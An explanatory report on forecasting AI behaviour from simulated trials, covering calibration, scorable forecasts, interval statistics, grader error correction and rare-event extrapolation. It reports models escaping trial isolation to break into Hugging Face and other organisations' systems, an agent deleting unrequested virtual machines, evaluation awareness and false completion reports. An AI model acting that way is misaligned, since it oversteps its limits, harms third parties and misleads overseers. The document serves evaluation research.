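# Expert predictions of AI behaviour from simulated trials: how reliable they are and how to check their calibration

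## Simulated trials, deployment and the meaning of calibration

In a simulated trial, developers or outside experts run an AI system in a constructed or replayed setting to learn how it would behave in real use. Deployment is that real use, in which real people talk to the system or it works on real computers, whether it is available to the public or only to the developer's own staff. Most of the systems concerned are language models, which write text in answer to a message, or agents, which use a language model to take actions such as searching a mailbox or editing a file. A developer has to decide whether to release a system while it has only trials to go on, so someone has to predict from them how the system will behave in deployment.

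Calibration is one measure of how good such predictions are. A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, of the events they give a 10% chance, about one in ten happen.

In a hypothetical example, a telephone company wants to release an assistant that handles customers' account requests, such as changing an address or ending a contract. Its staff worry that the assistant might tell a customer it has made a change when it has not (a false confirmation), or show one customer's details to another (a disclosure).

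### Three kinds of trial

In the simplest trial, a tester writes a scenario and runs the AI on it. For the account assistant, the scenario might be a message from a man who wants to cancel his late mother's contract and has none of her passwords. A grader then decides whether the reply shows the behaviour. The grader can be a person, a program or a model.

Written scenarios let testers probe rare and serious failures directly, but they are poor for estimating how often anything will happen. If an assistant fails in 30 of 100 scenarios that testers wrote to trip it up, that does not mean it will fail with 30% of customers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, add that a written set may leave out whole areas of use in which a new model misbehaves, and that models sometimes infer from the artificial setting that someone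 is testing them.

Their alternative is to replay real conversations, which they tried with about 1.3 million from OpenAI's ChatGPT. They take a random sample of user messages from recent use of the old model and delete everything that came after each one. The new model then writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for the behaviour in question. The share of replies that show the behaviour is the predicted rate for deployment. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates. Suppose the telephone company does this with 10,000 requests from the log of its previous assistant, and the grader finds 20 false confirmations and no disclosures. The predicted rate of false confirmations is then 0.2%.

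A replay of this kind covers only one reply, because the customer's next message in the log was an answer to the old assistant. A longer replay needs a stand-in for the customer. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses simulated users in that role and checks how closely their replies match what the recorded users wrote. To test whether the simulated user adapts to what the agent does, it also replays each session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user objected to and one told to avoid them.

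Agents need a third kind of trial because what they do matters as well as what they write. Testers usually run them in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries out the agent's actions and limits their effect on the outside world. The isolation is needed because, as Williams and colleagues point out, an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm that the trial is meant to forecast during the trial itself.

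ShellBench, a set of everyday tasks for agents, shows what such a constructed world can contain: emails, calendars, spreadsheets, receipts and chats, with some outdated information and some phishing messages. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. The researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions, and even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. The same system in the same situation can therefore do well on one run and badly on the next, so a single trial, however realistic, reveals little about how often it will do either.

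### What a system can do, and how often it will do it

Some trials test what a system can do, and others test what it tends to do. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan gives the example of offering useful instructions for building weapons as a capability, and of gender bias in rating job applications as a tendency. One success shows that a system has an ability, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. For example, researchers discovered only after the release of GPT-3, an early language model, that having a model write out its reasoning step by step helps, and Chan notes that this brought large and unexpected improvements on many tasks.

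Testers who measure ability also remove obstacles that real users would face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests without the filters and monitoring of its released models, because it wants to know what the underlying model can do. That is sensible for this purpose, but it makes the results a bad guide to how often a behaviour would occur in ordinary use. If a tester talks the account assistant into a disclosure on the fortieth attempt, the assistant might never make one to an ordinary customer, or it might make one a week.

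Predictions of what a system will do come in two forms. One is a rate forecast, which states how often a behaviour will occur per unit of exposure (the number of occasions on which it could occur). The telephone company expects 200,000 requests in the first month. If it takes its replay result at face value, it forecasts 2 false confirmations per 1,000 requests, or 400 in the month.

Disclosures are harder to predict because the replay produced none. Even one would be serious, so the managers mainly want to know whether any will happen. The company's experts give a probability forecast of 10% for at least one disclosure in the first month.

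Exposure connects the two forms. If every request carries the same small chance *r* of a disclosure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disclosure in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If *r* is one in two million, this probability is about 10% for 200,000 requests and about 63% for two million, even though the assistant and the rate are the same in both cases. A probability forecast is therefore nearly useless unless it states the number of requests it covers. The experts' 10% rests on their judgement, because a trial of 10,000 requests is far too small to reveal a rate of one in two million.

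The two forms also need to be checked differently afterwards. A single rate forecast can be judged by how close it was to the actual rate. If the company predicted 400 false confirmations for the month and there were 800, the forecast had a multiplicative error of 2x. Williams and colleagues call closeness in this sense "rate calibration". A single probability forecast, such as a 10% chance of the disclosure, cannot be judged this way because the disclosure either happens or does not.

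### Calibration and resolution

Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, is easiest to understand in weather forecasting, because forecasters state probabilities every day and soon learn the outcome. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described programmes in the United States in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures, and concluded that forecasters can do so reliably. But not every forecast is well calibrated. In an example from the Met Office, the British weather service, the forecast gave a 65% chance that the temperature would fall in the top fifth of its range, when the actual chance was nearer 55%.

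Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100, and three forecasters each give a chance of rain every morning.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days with that forecast | Days on which it rained | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Ben | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Ben | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Cora | 5% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Cora | 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

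Ada gives the same forecast every day: the base rate, which is the overall frequency of rain in the town. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow, because she gives the same probability before a storm as before a cloudless day. Ben is also calibrated, but he gives different probabilities to days that turn out differently, which is called resolution. Cora distinguishes wet days from dry ones as well as Ben does, but her probabilities are too extreme.

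The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert explain that calibration and resolution are independent of each other. Only poor calibration can be corrected afterwards with statistics. Someone who has Cora's record can read her 90% as 60% and her 5% as 10%, which makes her forecasts as useful as Ben's. No correction can turn Ada's forecasts into Ben's, because calibration "cannot introduce case-specific information" that the original forecast lacked, as the weather paper *Calibrating ensemble reliability whilst preserving spatial structure* (2014) puts it.

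The same paper gives the rule for using a calibrated probability, which is to act when the probability exceeds the loss from acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Suppose carrying an umbrella loses a person 1 point and getting wet loses 5, so the threshold is 20%. A person who listens to Ada carries the umbrella on all 100 days and loses 100 points. A person who listens to Ben carries it on 40 days, gets wet on 6 of the others, and loses 40 + 30 = 70 points. The 30-point difference comes entirely from resolution.

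Some AI systems allow forecasts with more resolution than others. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding and another as the fog thickens, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can get a good forecast for the trip. For two of the six, no simple rule links road and fog to success, so a forecaster may be able to offer little more than the average. For a new model, the equivalent of Ada's forecast is that each behaviour will be as common as it was in the previous model. A simple prediction like this, which an expert or a method ought to beat, is called a baseline forecast.

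One probability forecast therefore cannot be called calibrated or uncalibrated. If Ben gives a 10% chance of rain and it rains, he may be a bad forecaster, or this may be the one day in ten when rain should follow such a forecast. A single day can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. The weather paper requires at least 200 cases before it corrects a group of forecasts. Even then, the results vary by chance. Among 200 days with a true 10% chance of rain, one should expect 20 wet days, give or take about four. The telephone company's experts have made only one forecast about disclosures, so whatever happens in the first month will not show whether they are calibrated.

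Chan proposes a way to collect predictions faster. Experts see the results of a first set of tests on a model and predict, without running the model, whether it will succeed at each task in a second set. A judge then compares their predictions with the actual results. Chan treats a score near 50% on these yes-or-no questions as evidence of poor understanding, but a high score doesn't necessarily show good understanding. If the model succeeds at nine tasks in ten, an expert who always answers "yes" gets 90% right and has done no more than Ada does. The exercise also measures only how well people predict one test from another, and deployment differs from the first tests more than the second tests do.

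### Where a prediction can fail

That step has several links, and a prediction can break at any of them.

- There may be too few trials to show a rare behaviour: OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for its replayed conversations at about 1 in 200,000 messages.
- The inputs may differ, because a new feature, a news event or the time of year brings requests that the old conversations do not contain.
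- The environment may differ, and on ShellBench, by UA.News' account, Meta's model Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one software environment and 38.1% in another.
- The model may recognise the test and behave differently because of it, which researchers call evaluation awareness.
- The grader may miss the behaviour or find it where it is absent, and if the same grader marks both the trial and the deployment, the two rates can agree and both be wrong.
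- Users may adapt to what the new system can do, whereas the messages in a replayed conversation stay as they were.

Events in the summer of 2026 showed that developers can misjudge even the conditions of the trial. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how, in July, the company's models under test got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27 and that the staff on call let the evaluation continue. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during trials that both the company and its testing partner had believed were closed to the internet.

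A forecast must first specify what counts as the behaviour and how many requests it covers, or nobody can score it. The trial counts then have to be converted into a rate, with a margin for chance, and someone has to check whether the trial resembled deployment closely enough for that rate to apply there. Once the outcomes are known, it is possible to measure calibration and compare forecasts with a baseline. The record of past predictions about AI comes next, along with the choice of which experts to ask and how much weight to give each. The hardest case is when only deployment can show whether a prediction was right. In every case, the experts have to tell the people who decide on release how confident they are.

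## Writing a prediction that can be scored later

Suppose the telephone company builds version 2 of its assistant, which can delete customers' records as well as change them. Before release, testers run it in 3,000 independent simulated conversations. In 6 of them, the assistant tells the customer that it has completed an action when it has not. This is a false completion report, a more general name for the earlier version's false confirmation. None of the 3,000 conversations contains an unrequested deletion, in which the assistant deletes a customer's records without being asked. The company expects one million conversations in the first four weeks after release.

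A manager who sees these results might tell the board that "the model rarely misleads users". Nobody could show that this was wrong, because "rarely" might mean one conversation in 100 or one in 100,000. Over a million conversations, that is either 10,000 misled customers or 10. Developers publish similar claims in system cards, the documents that report their tests of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model goes beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, "though absolute rates remain low". A reader cannot tell what rate would have counted as high. In the same card, OpenAI estimates that its grader would mark about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies as violating the harassment policy, which later measurements can contradict.

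The manager's claim can take three forms that someone could score:

- Rate forecast: 2 in every 1,000 conversations will contain a false completion report.
- Probability forecast: there is a 10% chance that the rate will be above 4 per 1,000.
- Interval: there is an 80% chance that the rate will be between 1 and 4 per 1,000.

The rate is taken unchanged from the trial (6 in 3,000) and implies 2,000 false completion reports in a million conversations. The other two numbers are the experts' judgement. They show whether a result of 5 per 1,000 would surprise them, which the rate alone does not. As with disclosures, the company wants the probability of at least one unrequested deletion, in this case in the first million conversations.

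### What the forecast has to fix

People could still argue afterwards about what counts as a false completion report. The assistant might write that an address "will change shortly" when it never does, or submit a cancellation that another system rejects overnight. If the definition doesn't cover these cases, whoever counts them can raise or lower the rate by choosing how to classify them. The company could define a false completion report as a reply that states a change has been made when the account log at that moment shows no such change.

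"Unrequested deletion" also needs a careful definition. OpenAI describes a case from its own offices in which a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them and deleted three others without asking. A definition that covered only cases where the user had requested no deletion at all would miss this one. The telephone company should count the deletion of any record that the customer did not ask the assistant to delete, even if they asked it to delete something else.

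The definition also determines who can score the prediction. Williams and colleagues count a "fabricated fact" only if the model's private reasoning indicates that the information is untrue, so outsiders who cannot read that reasoning are unable to apply the definition as written.

A prediction also needs a unit of exposure, such as a reply or a conversation. If each reply independently has a 0.2% chance of containing a false completion report, a conversation with ten replies has a chance of about 2%. A forecast of "0.2%" with no unit could be right or wrong by a factor of ten, depending on which unit is used. Williams and colleagues count replies, while the telephone company counts conversations and counts a conversation with three false completion reports once.

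A forecaster also needs to specify whose conversations the prediction covers. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues cover ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and exclude business accounts and any chat with an attached file, so a surge of misbehaviour among business customers would not count against them. If the telephone company's trial simulated households but the first real users are small firms with complicated contracts, a forecaster who named no population could take credit if the result is good, and attribute it to the different customers if it is bad.

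A fixed time window stops people from scoring the forecast on a convenient week. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions complicate the comparison. They committed to the period from 7 to 21 days after release. The telephone company chooses the first four weeks, but its traffic estimate may be wrong. If three million conversations arrive instead of one million, the rate forecast still applies, but the forecast total of 2,000 does not, and an unrequested deletion becomes more likely. The deletion forecast is safer if it covers the first million conversations, however long they take.

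The grader has caused the most trouble in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 56 in every 100,000 replies would be marked as potential harassment. Less than three months later, OpenAI wrote that it had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 estimates against real use. Its estimate for the newer model was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the earlier figure. But when OpenAI ran both models through the new simulation, it found no significant difference in harassment between them, so the drop probably has more to do with the change in measurement than with the models.

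To avoid this, a developer has to keep the old grader, with its exact instructions and the rest of the trial software, and run it again on the real conversations. An unchanged grader will also repeat its mistakes. When GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on a test for hateful content, OpenAI found that the grader had penalised translations of abusive text, which the company's policies allow. A forecast should therefore state who may overrule the grader and on what grounds.

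Safeguards outside the model can also change the rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. That estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected fewer violations in real use because other systems also block bad replies. If fewer did occur, a reader could not tell whether the safeguards had worked or the estimated violation rate had been too high. Instructions to the model also count as safeguards. OpenAI released earlier models with extra prompts telling them to be careful with users' data, and for GPT-5.6 it replaced those prompts with training. The telephone company has a screen that asks customers to confirm before the assistant deletes anything, so its forecast has to specify whether the screen is on.

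Finally, the forecast needs a baseline. Suppose the previous assistant made false completion reports in 3 of every 1,000 conversations in its last month, and version 2 makes them in 2.4. The forecast of 2 was wrong by a factor of 1.2, but simply predicting the old rate of 3 would have been wrong by a factor of 1.25, so the trial barely improved the forecast. The baseline should be chosen in advance, because a company that chooses it afterwards can always find one that its forecast beats. Chan suggests using as a baseline a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. Experts who do worse than this group probably do not understand how the test results carry over.

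With all of this fixed, the company's forecast of false completion reports might read:

> If the company releases version 2 with the deletion screen on, 2 in every 1,000 conversations with household customers in the first four weeks will contain a false completion report, according to the grader archived on 1 October. There is an 80% chance that the rate will be between 1 and 4 per 1,000. The baseline is 3 per 1,000.

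Even a prediction that nothing new will go wrong can be scored if it has a threshold. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 replies or more. They based the threshold on their sample size of about 700,000. A behaviour that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 should appear about 20 times in that sample, and the chance of it appearing fewer than 10 times is 0.5%. If there are up to ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them appears fewer than 10 times is at most 5%. The weak point is their assumption that the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least 10 times. Their evidence was one fairly common behaviour that the audit would have caught in an earlier model.

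### Registration, blinding and amendments

A forecaster freezes a forecast by saving it in a form that nobody can alter, and registers it by depositing a dated copy with someone else. Without these steps, forecasters can drop the behaviours they got wrong or remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues deposited their predictions in the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans, along with the list of behaviours, the time window, the scoring rule and the statistical tests.

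Forecasters also must not know the outcome, so Chan has them predict without running the model. Nobody can run a deployment in advance, but data accumulate quickly once it starts, and an expert who has read the first week's complaints is no longer predicting. Chan also warns that a developer who runs the test may adjust the results to fit its predictions. The telephone company could reduce both risks by having outside auditors grade the real conversations without seeing the forecast.

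An honest amendment to a registered prediction does no harm if readers can see it. Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. Their estimate for harassment fell from about 47 per 100,000 in the system card to 36.5. By their account, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The revised predictions are still weaker than predictions made before release, because the model had been in public use for six weeks and team members could have formed an impression of it. Williams and colleagues therefore describe the forecasts as blind to the outcomes, but not as made entirely before deployment. In its public summary in June, OpenAI calls them pre-registered and does not mention the revision.

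After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found that one of the baseline rates, entered as 74 per 100,000, should have been 267.7. The simulation had scored better on average than the previous model's rates, but after the correction it scored slightly worse. Neither difference was statistically significant. They published the results for the first predictions, the revised predictions and the corrected analysis, so readers can see how much each change mattered.

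Their dates also show why a registration needs an exact time. They place the first registration before the release of GPT-5.4, but OpenAI published the system card on 5 March, and the measurement window of 12 to 26 March also counts from that day. A difference in time zones might explain the discrepancy, which hardly matters when the data come from a week later but would matter for a forecast about the first day.

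Definitions need the same treatment as predictions. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and its change log shows that on 9 September the company revised the name and substance of a section on the model's reasoning about how it will be graded. Anyone scoring a prediction from the first week can see from the log that the wording has since changed.

### When the forecast changes the system

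Developers often respond to a forecast of bad behaviour by fixing the behaviour. OpenAI reports that its simulations have already influenced its safeguards and deployment decisions. When it released GPT-6 Astra, it also said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. Users may therefore receive a different system from the one the experts made predictions about.

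Suppose the telephone company's managers want to prevent the 2,000 false completion reports. They add a check that compares every "done" with the account log before the customer sees it, and the real rate falls to 0.1 per 1,000. The forecast of 2 per 1,000 is now 20 times too high, so the experts score very badly even though their warning led the managers to fix the problem.

Conditional forecasts solve this problem. The experts predict 2 per 1,000 if the company releases version 2 without the log check, and 0.2 per 1,000 if it releases it with the check. After release, the company scores the forecast whose condition came true and voids the other, counting it as neither right nor wrong. If it cancels the release, both are void. Stating the condition also makes clear whether the experts should assume repairs. Otherwise, two experts who disagree only about what the managers will do might predict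 2 and 0.2.

The company can still learn something from a void forecast by running the version without the check on conversations recorded after release. That shows whether the experts anticipated what customers would ask, but it is still a simulated trial. The same limit applies to OpenAI's claim that the safeguards on its public products at the time of the Hugging Face incident would have prevented it. Those safeguards were not in place during the incident, so OpenAI bases the claim on tests it ran afterwards.

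A condition should be something that anyone can check on the day of release, such as whether the log check is on. "If real customers behave like the simulated ones" is a bad condition because it lets the forecaster void any failure. Williams and colleagues come close to setting such a condition when they advise readers to treat their estimates as conditional on the traffic they sampled, but they did score those estimates against real traffic. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their safety tests and let outside experts review them. Their proposal is about tests for dangerous abilities, but a list of assumptions would suit forecasts too. If a forecast then fails because real customers behave differently from the simulated ones, it still counts as wrong, and the list helps to explain why.

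## Turning trial counts into a predicted rate

The forecast of 2 false completion reports per 1,000 conversations is the rate observed in the trial, where 6 of 3,000 conversations contained one. Another 3,000 conversations with the same assistant might contain 4, or 9. We can use the counts to estimate how far the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% if we assume, for now, that the simulated customers ask for the same things as the real ones, in the same proportions.

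### Six failures in 3,000

The margin of error in most textbooks extends equally far on both sides of the observed rate. For 6 failures in 3,000 conversations, it gives a range of 0.04% to 0.36%. It works badly when failures are few. If there are none, it gives a range from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that 3,000 conversations are enough to show the failure is impossible.

The Jeffreys interval avoids this problem. It starts from a spread of possible rates, the Beta(½, ½) distribution, which carries about as much weight as half a failure and half a success. After *K* failures in *N* trials, the spread becomes Beta(*K* + ½, *N* − *K* + ½). Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% leaves the 95% interval. For 6 failures in 3,000 trials, it runs from about 0.08% to 0.41%, or roughly 800 to 4,100 false completion reports per million conversations.

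The interval is wide because there were only six failures, and the 2,994 clean conversations do little to narrow it. To estimate the rate to within about 20% either way, the testers would need around 100 failures, which at this rate would take 50,000 conversations. Chance variation in deployment adds little uncertainty by comparison. If the true rate is exactly 0.2%, the number of failures in a million conversations will almost always be within 100 of 2,000.

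The experts gave an 80% chance that the rate would be between 1 and 4 per 1,000. The 80% Jeffreys interval is slightly narrower, at 1.2 to 3.3 per 1,000. The experts also gave a 10% chance of a rate above 4 per 1,000, compared with about 3% based on the counts alone. Their forecast therefore allows for some difference between real and simulated customers.

The previous assistant's rate, 3 per 1,000, also lies inside the 95% interval. An assistant with that same rate would produce six or fewer failures in 3,000 conversations about 21% of the time, so the trial is weak evidence that version 2 is an improvement.

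### No failures in 3,000

None of the 3,000 conversations contained an unrequested deletion. If the true rate is *r* and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean trial is (1 − *r*)^3,000. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the trial is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *r*)^3,000 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 3,000 × log(1 − *r*) = log 0.05, and log 0.05 is very close to −3. When *r* is small, log(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so *r* ≈ 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For any number of clean trials *N*, the same steps give an upper limit of 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the telephone company, a limit of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 deletions in a million conversations.

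The trial can rule out a deletion rate of 1 in 100, but it barely distinguishes between the rates that the managers care about:

| True rate of deletions | Chance of none in 3,000 conversations | Expected number in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1 |

To bring the limit down to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean trials, three times the number of real conversations it expects in the first four weeks. If one trial ended in a deletion, the company would need about 4.7 million. By the same arithmetic, about 600,000 clean replies would bring the limit down to 1 in 200,000, the rate below which OpenAI's replayed conversations stop being informative.

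A forecaster who has seen no failures still has to predict a specific rate, not just an upper limit. Predicting zero would overstate what the trials show, and it would make the multiplicative error impossible to calculate, since that would mean dividing by zero. Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces *K*/*N* with (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), the mean of the distribution behind the Jeffreys interval. For 0 deletions in 3,000 trials, this gives about 1 in 6,000, or 167 deletions in a million conversations.

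That number depends entirely on the size of the trial. If the trial found no deletions and 20 then happened in a million real conversations, the smoothed forecast would be about eight times too high. Smoothing keeps the error finite, but a large error of this kind mostly shows that the trial was small. In their pre-registered tests, Williams and colleagues instead score the forecasts against the raw outcome counts.

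The counts are even less useful for a probability forecast. With the Jeffreys distribution as the starting point, 0 deletions in 3,000 conversations implies a 95% chance of at least one in the next million. Assuming instead that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely raises this to 99.7%. An expert who gives 10% believes that the rate is around 1 in 9.5 million. The 3,000 conversations provide almost no support for that belief, so it has to come from other knowledge, for example that the screen asking customers to confirm a deletion worked with earlier assistants.

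### Repeated runs of one scenario

All of this assumes that the 3,000 conversations are independent. Suppose instead that the testers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one 30 times. If a scenario about a shared family account never leads to a deletion in 30 runs, the thirtieth run adds little to the first 29, and none of them tests what happens when a customer has two contracts.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike runs of the same scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.2, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 440 independent ones, and the upper limit on the deletion rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to only 100, and the limit is 3%.

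Rewording a harmful question can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude (powers of ten). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a separate model reword each of 309 such questions in 25 ways that kept the meaning and were not designed to trick anyone, and changes of that size were common. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts with the original wording, but 19% of the time with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

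Repeated runs do help show whether a particular request is as safe as it looks. When Angell and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 313 harmful questions once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. A tester with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between testing more requests and running each one more times, and testing more requests is usually better for estimating an overall rate.

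A tester who has already done the repeated runs can still calculate a valid interval by resampling whole scenarios. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review, does this with pairs of reviews. It classifies 65,704 pairs, but many come from the same scientific paper, so it draws 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculates the rate from all their pairs, and repeats this 10,000 times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. The telephone company could do the same with its 100 scenarios, although resampling doesn't help with deletions if the trial had none, because every resample will have none too.

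### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The grader flagged six conversations as false completion reports, but some of those flags may be wrong. Suppose staff check its work and find that it catches 80% of real false completion reports (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean conversations (its false-positive rate). Nearly all of the 3,000 conversations are clean, so it should wrongly flag about 3 of them, which leaves about 3 real failures among the six. If those 3 are 80% of the total, there were about 3.75 real failures in all 3,000 conversations, and the true rate is about 0.125%.

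The general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the company's numbers, the corrected rate is (0.2% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.125%, or 1,250 false completion reports in a million conversations instead of 2,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers, and shows that an uncorrected grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the company's grader, false alarms and missed failures cancel out at a true rate of about 0.5%. Below that rate, there are more false alarms than missed failures.

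The correction also adds uncertainty, because the company has only estimated the grader's error rates. Suppose its staff checked 50 real failures, of which the grader caught 40, and 2,000 clean conversations, of which it flagged 2. Lee and colleagues' interval, which allows for chance in both the trial and these checks, then runs from zero to about 0.47%. The corrected estimate is lower than the original, but the upper end of its interval is higher. The interval reaches zero because all six flags could be false alarms. Two false alarms in 2,000 are compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which would produce an average of nine false alarms in 3,000 clean conversations.

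The 50 real failures add almost nothing to the width of this interval. When a behaviour is rare, most of the uncertainty about the grader comes from its false alarms, so staff should spend most of their time checking clean conversations. Lee and colleagues propose checking a small sample of each kind first, then choosing how many more of each to check so that the interval is as short as possible. With only six flags, it is even simpler for someone to read all six conversations and determine which failures are real, which leaves only the failures that the grader missed to estimate.

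The formula gives no usable answer for some graders. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the classifier correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so its false-positive rate was 3.2%. When the observed rate is below 3.2%, the formula returns a negative number, which the study replaces with zero. A telephone company using that grader could learn nothing useful about a behaviour that occurs in 2 of every 1,000 conversations, however many conversations it ran.

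A grader that misses many failures causes a different problem. The formula's denominator is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which statisticians call *J*, and dividing by a small *J* magnifies any error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this can greatly amplify a bias if the grader behaves differently on the conversations used to check it than on those it scores. Comparing two models with a single set of checks is risky for the same reason. If staff measured the grader's errors on the old assistant, and version 2 words its confirmations less clearly, the corrected rates could differ only because the grader is less accurate on version 2.

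Lee and colleagues are more optimistic. They show that the correction stays unbiased when the checked answers and the trial have different distributions. The two results are compatible because the correction works even if failures are much more common in the checked sample than in the trial, as long as the grader catches the same fraction of failures and raises false alarms at the same rate in both.

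### Extrapolating to failures too rare to observe

The company cannot run three million trials for every serious failure its staff can think of, but a conversation without a deletion can still show how close the assistant came to one. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so each request has its own chance of leading to a deletion. A request that leads to a deletion once in 10,000 runs is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion, though a single run of either will almost certainly end without a deletion.

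Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this idea. Applied to the account assistant, it would have five steps:

1. Take 1,000 requests and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each one, which is the chance that the assistant's response to it includes an unrequested deletion.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier requests.
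3. Keep the ten highest scores. Treat the highest as typical of a 1-in-1,000 request, the second highest as typical of a 1-in-500 request, and so on down to 1 in 100.
4. Plot the logarithm of these fractions against the scores, and fit a straight line to the ten points.
5. Extend the line to 1 in 1,000,000, read off the score there, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight once the scores are high enough. They support this choice by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. The analogy doesn't prove the assumption, so the evidence for the method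 has to come from how well it forecasts.

Suppose that the 1-in-100 request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a deletion, and the 1-in-1,000 request has a chance of 1 in 10,000. In powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. A straight line in the scores means that it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten:

| How rare the request is | Chance that it causes a deletion | Source of the number |
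|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Trial |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Trial |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Extrapolation |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Extrapolation |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Extrapolation |

The riskiest request in a million would thus have about a 1-in-15 chance of causing a deletion. Adding up the risk from all million requests gives about 1.3 expected deletions and a roughly 73% chance of at least one, which is the kind of estimate the managers wanted and the rule of three could not give them. Most of the expected deletions come from hundreds of requests that are each much safer than the riskiest one. Jones and colleagues observed the same thing in their experiments, where the total risk could be high even though no single query was likely to produce the behaviour.

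### How well the extrapolation has worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological hazards, made forecasts from a small sample of the queries, and compared the forecasts with the results from a much larger sample. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic built them from. Both Claude models date from 2024 and are several generations older than the systems in use in 2026.

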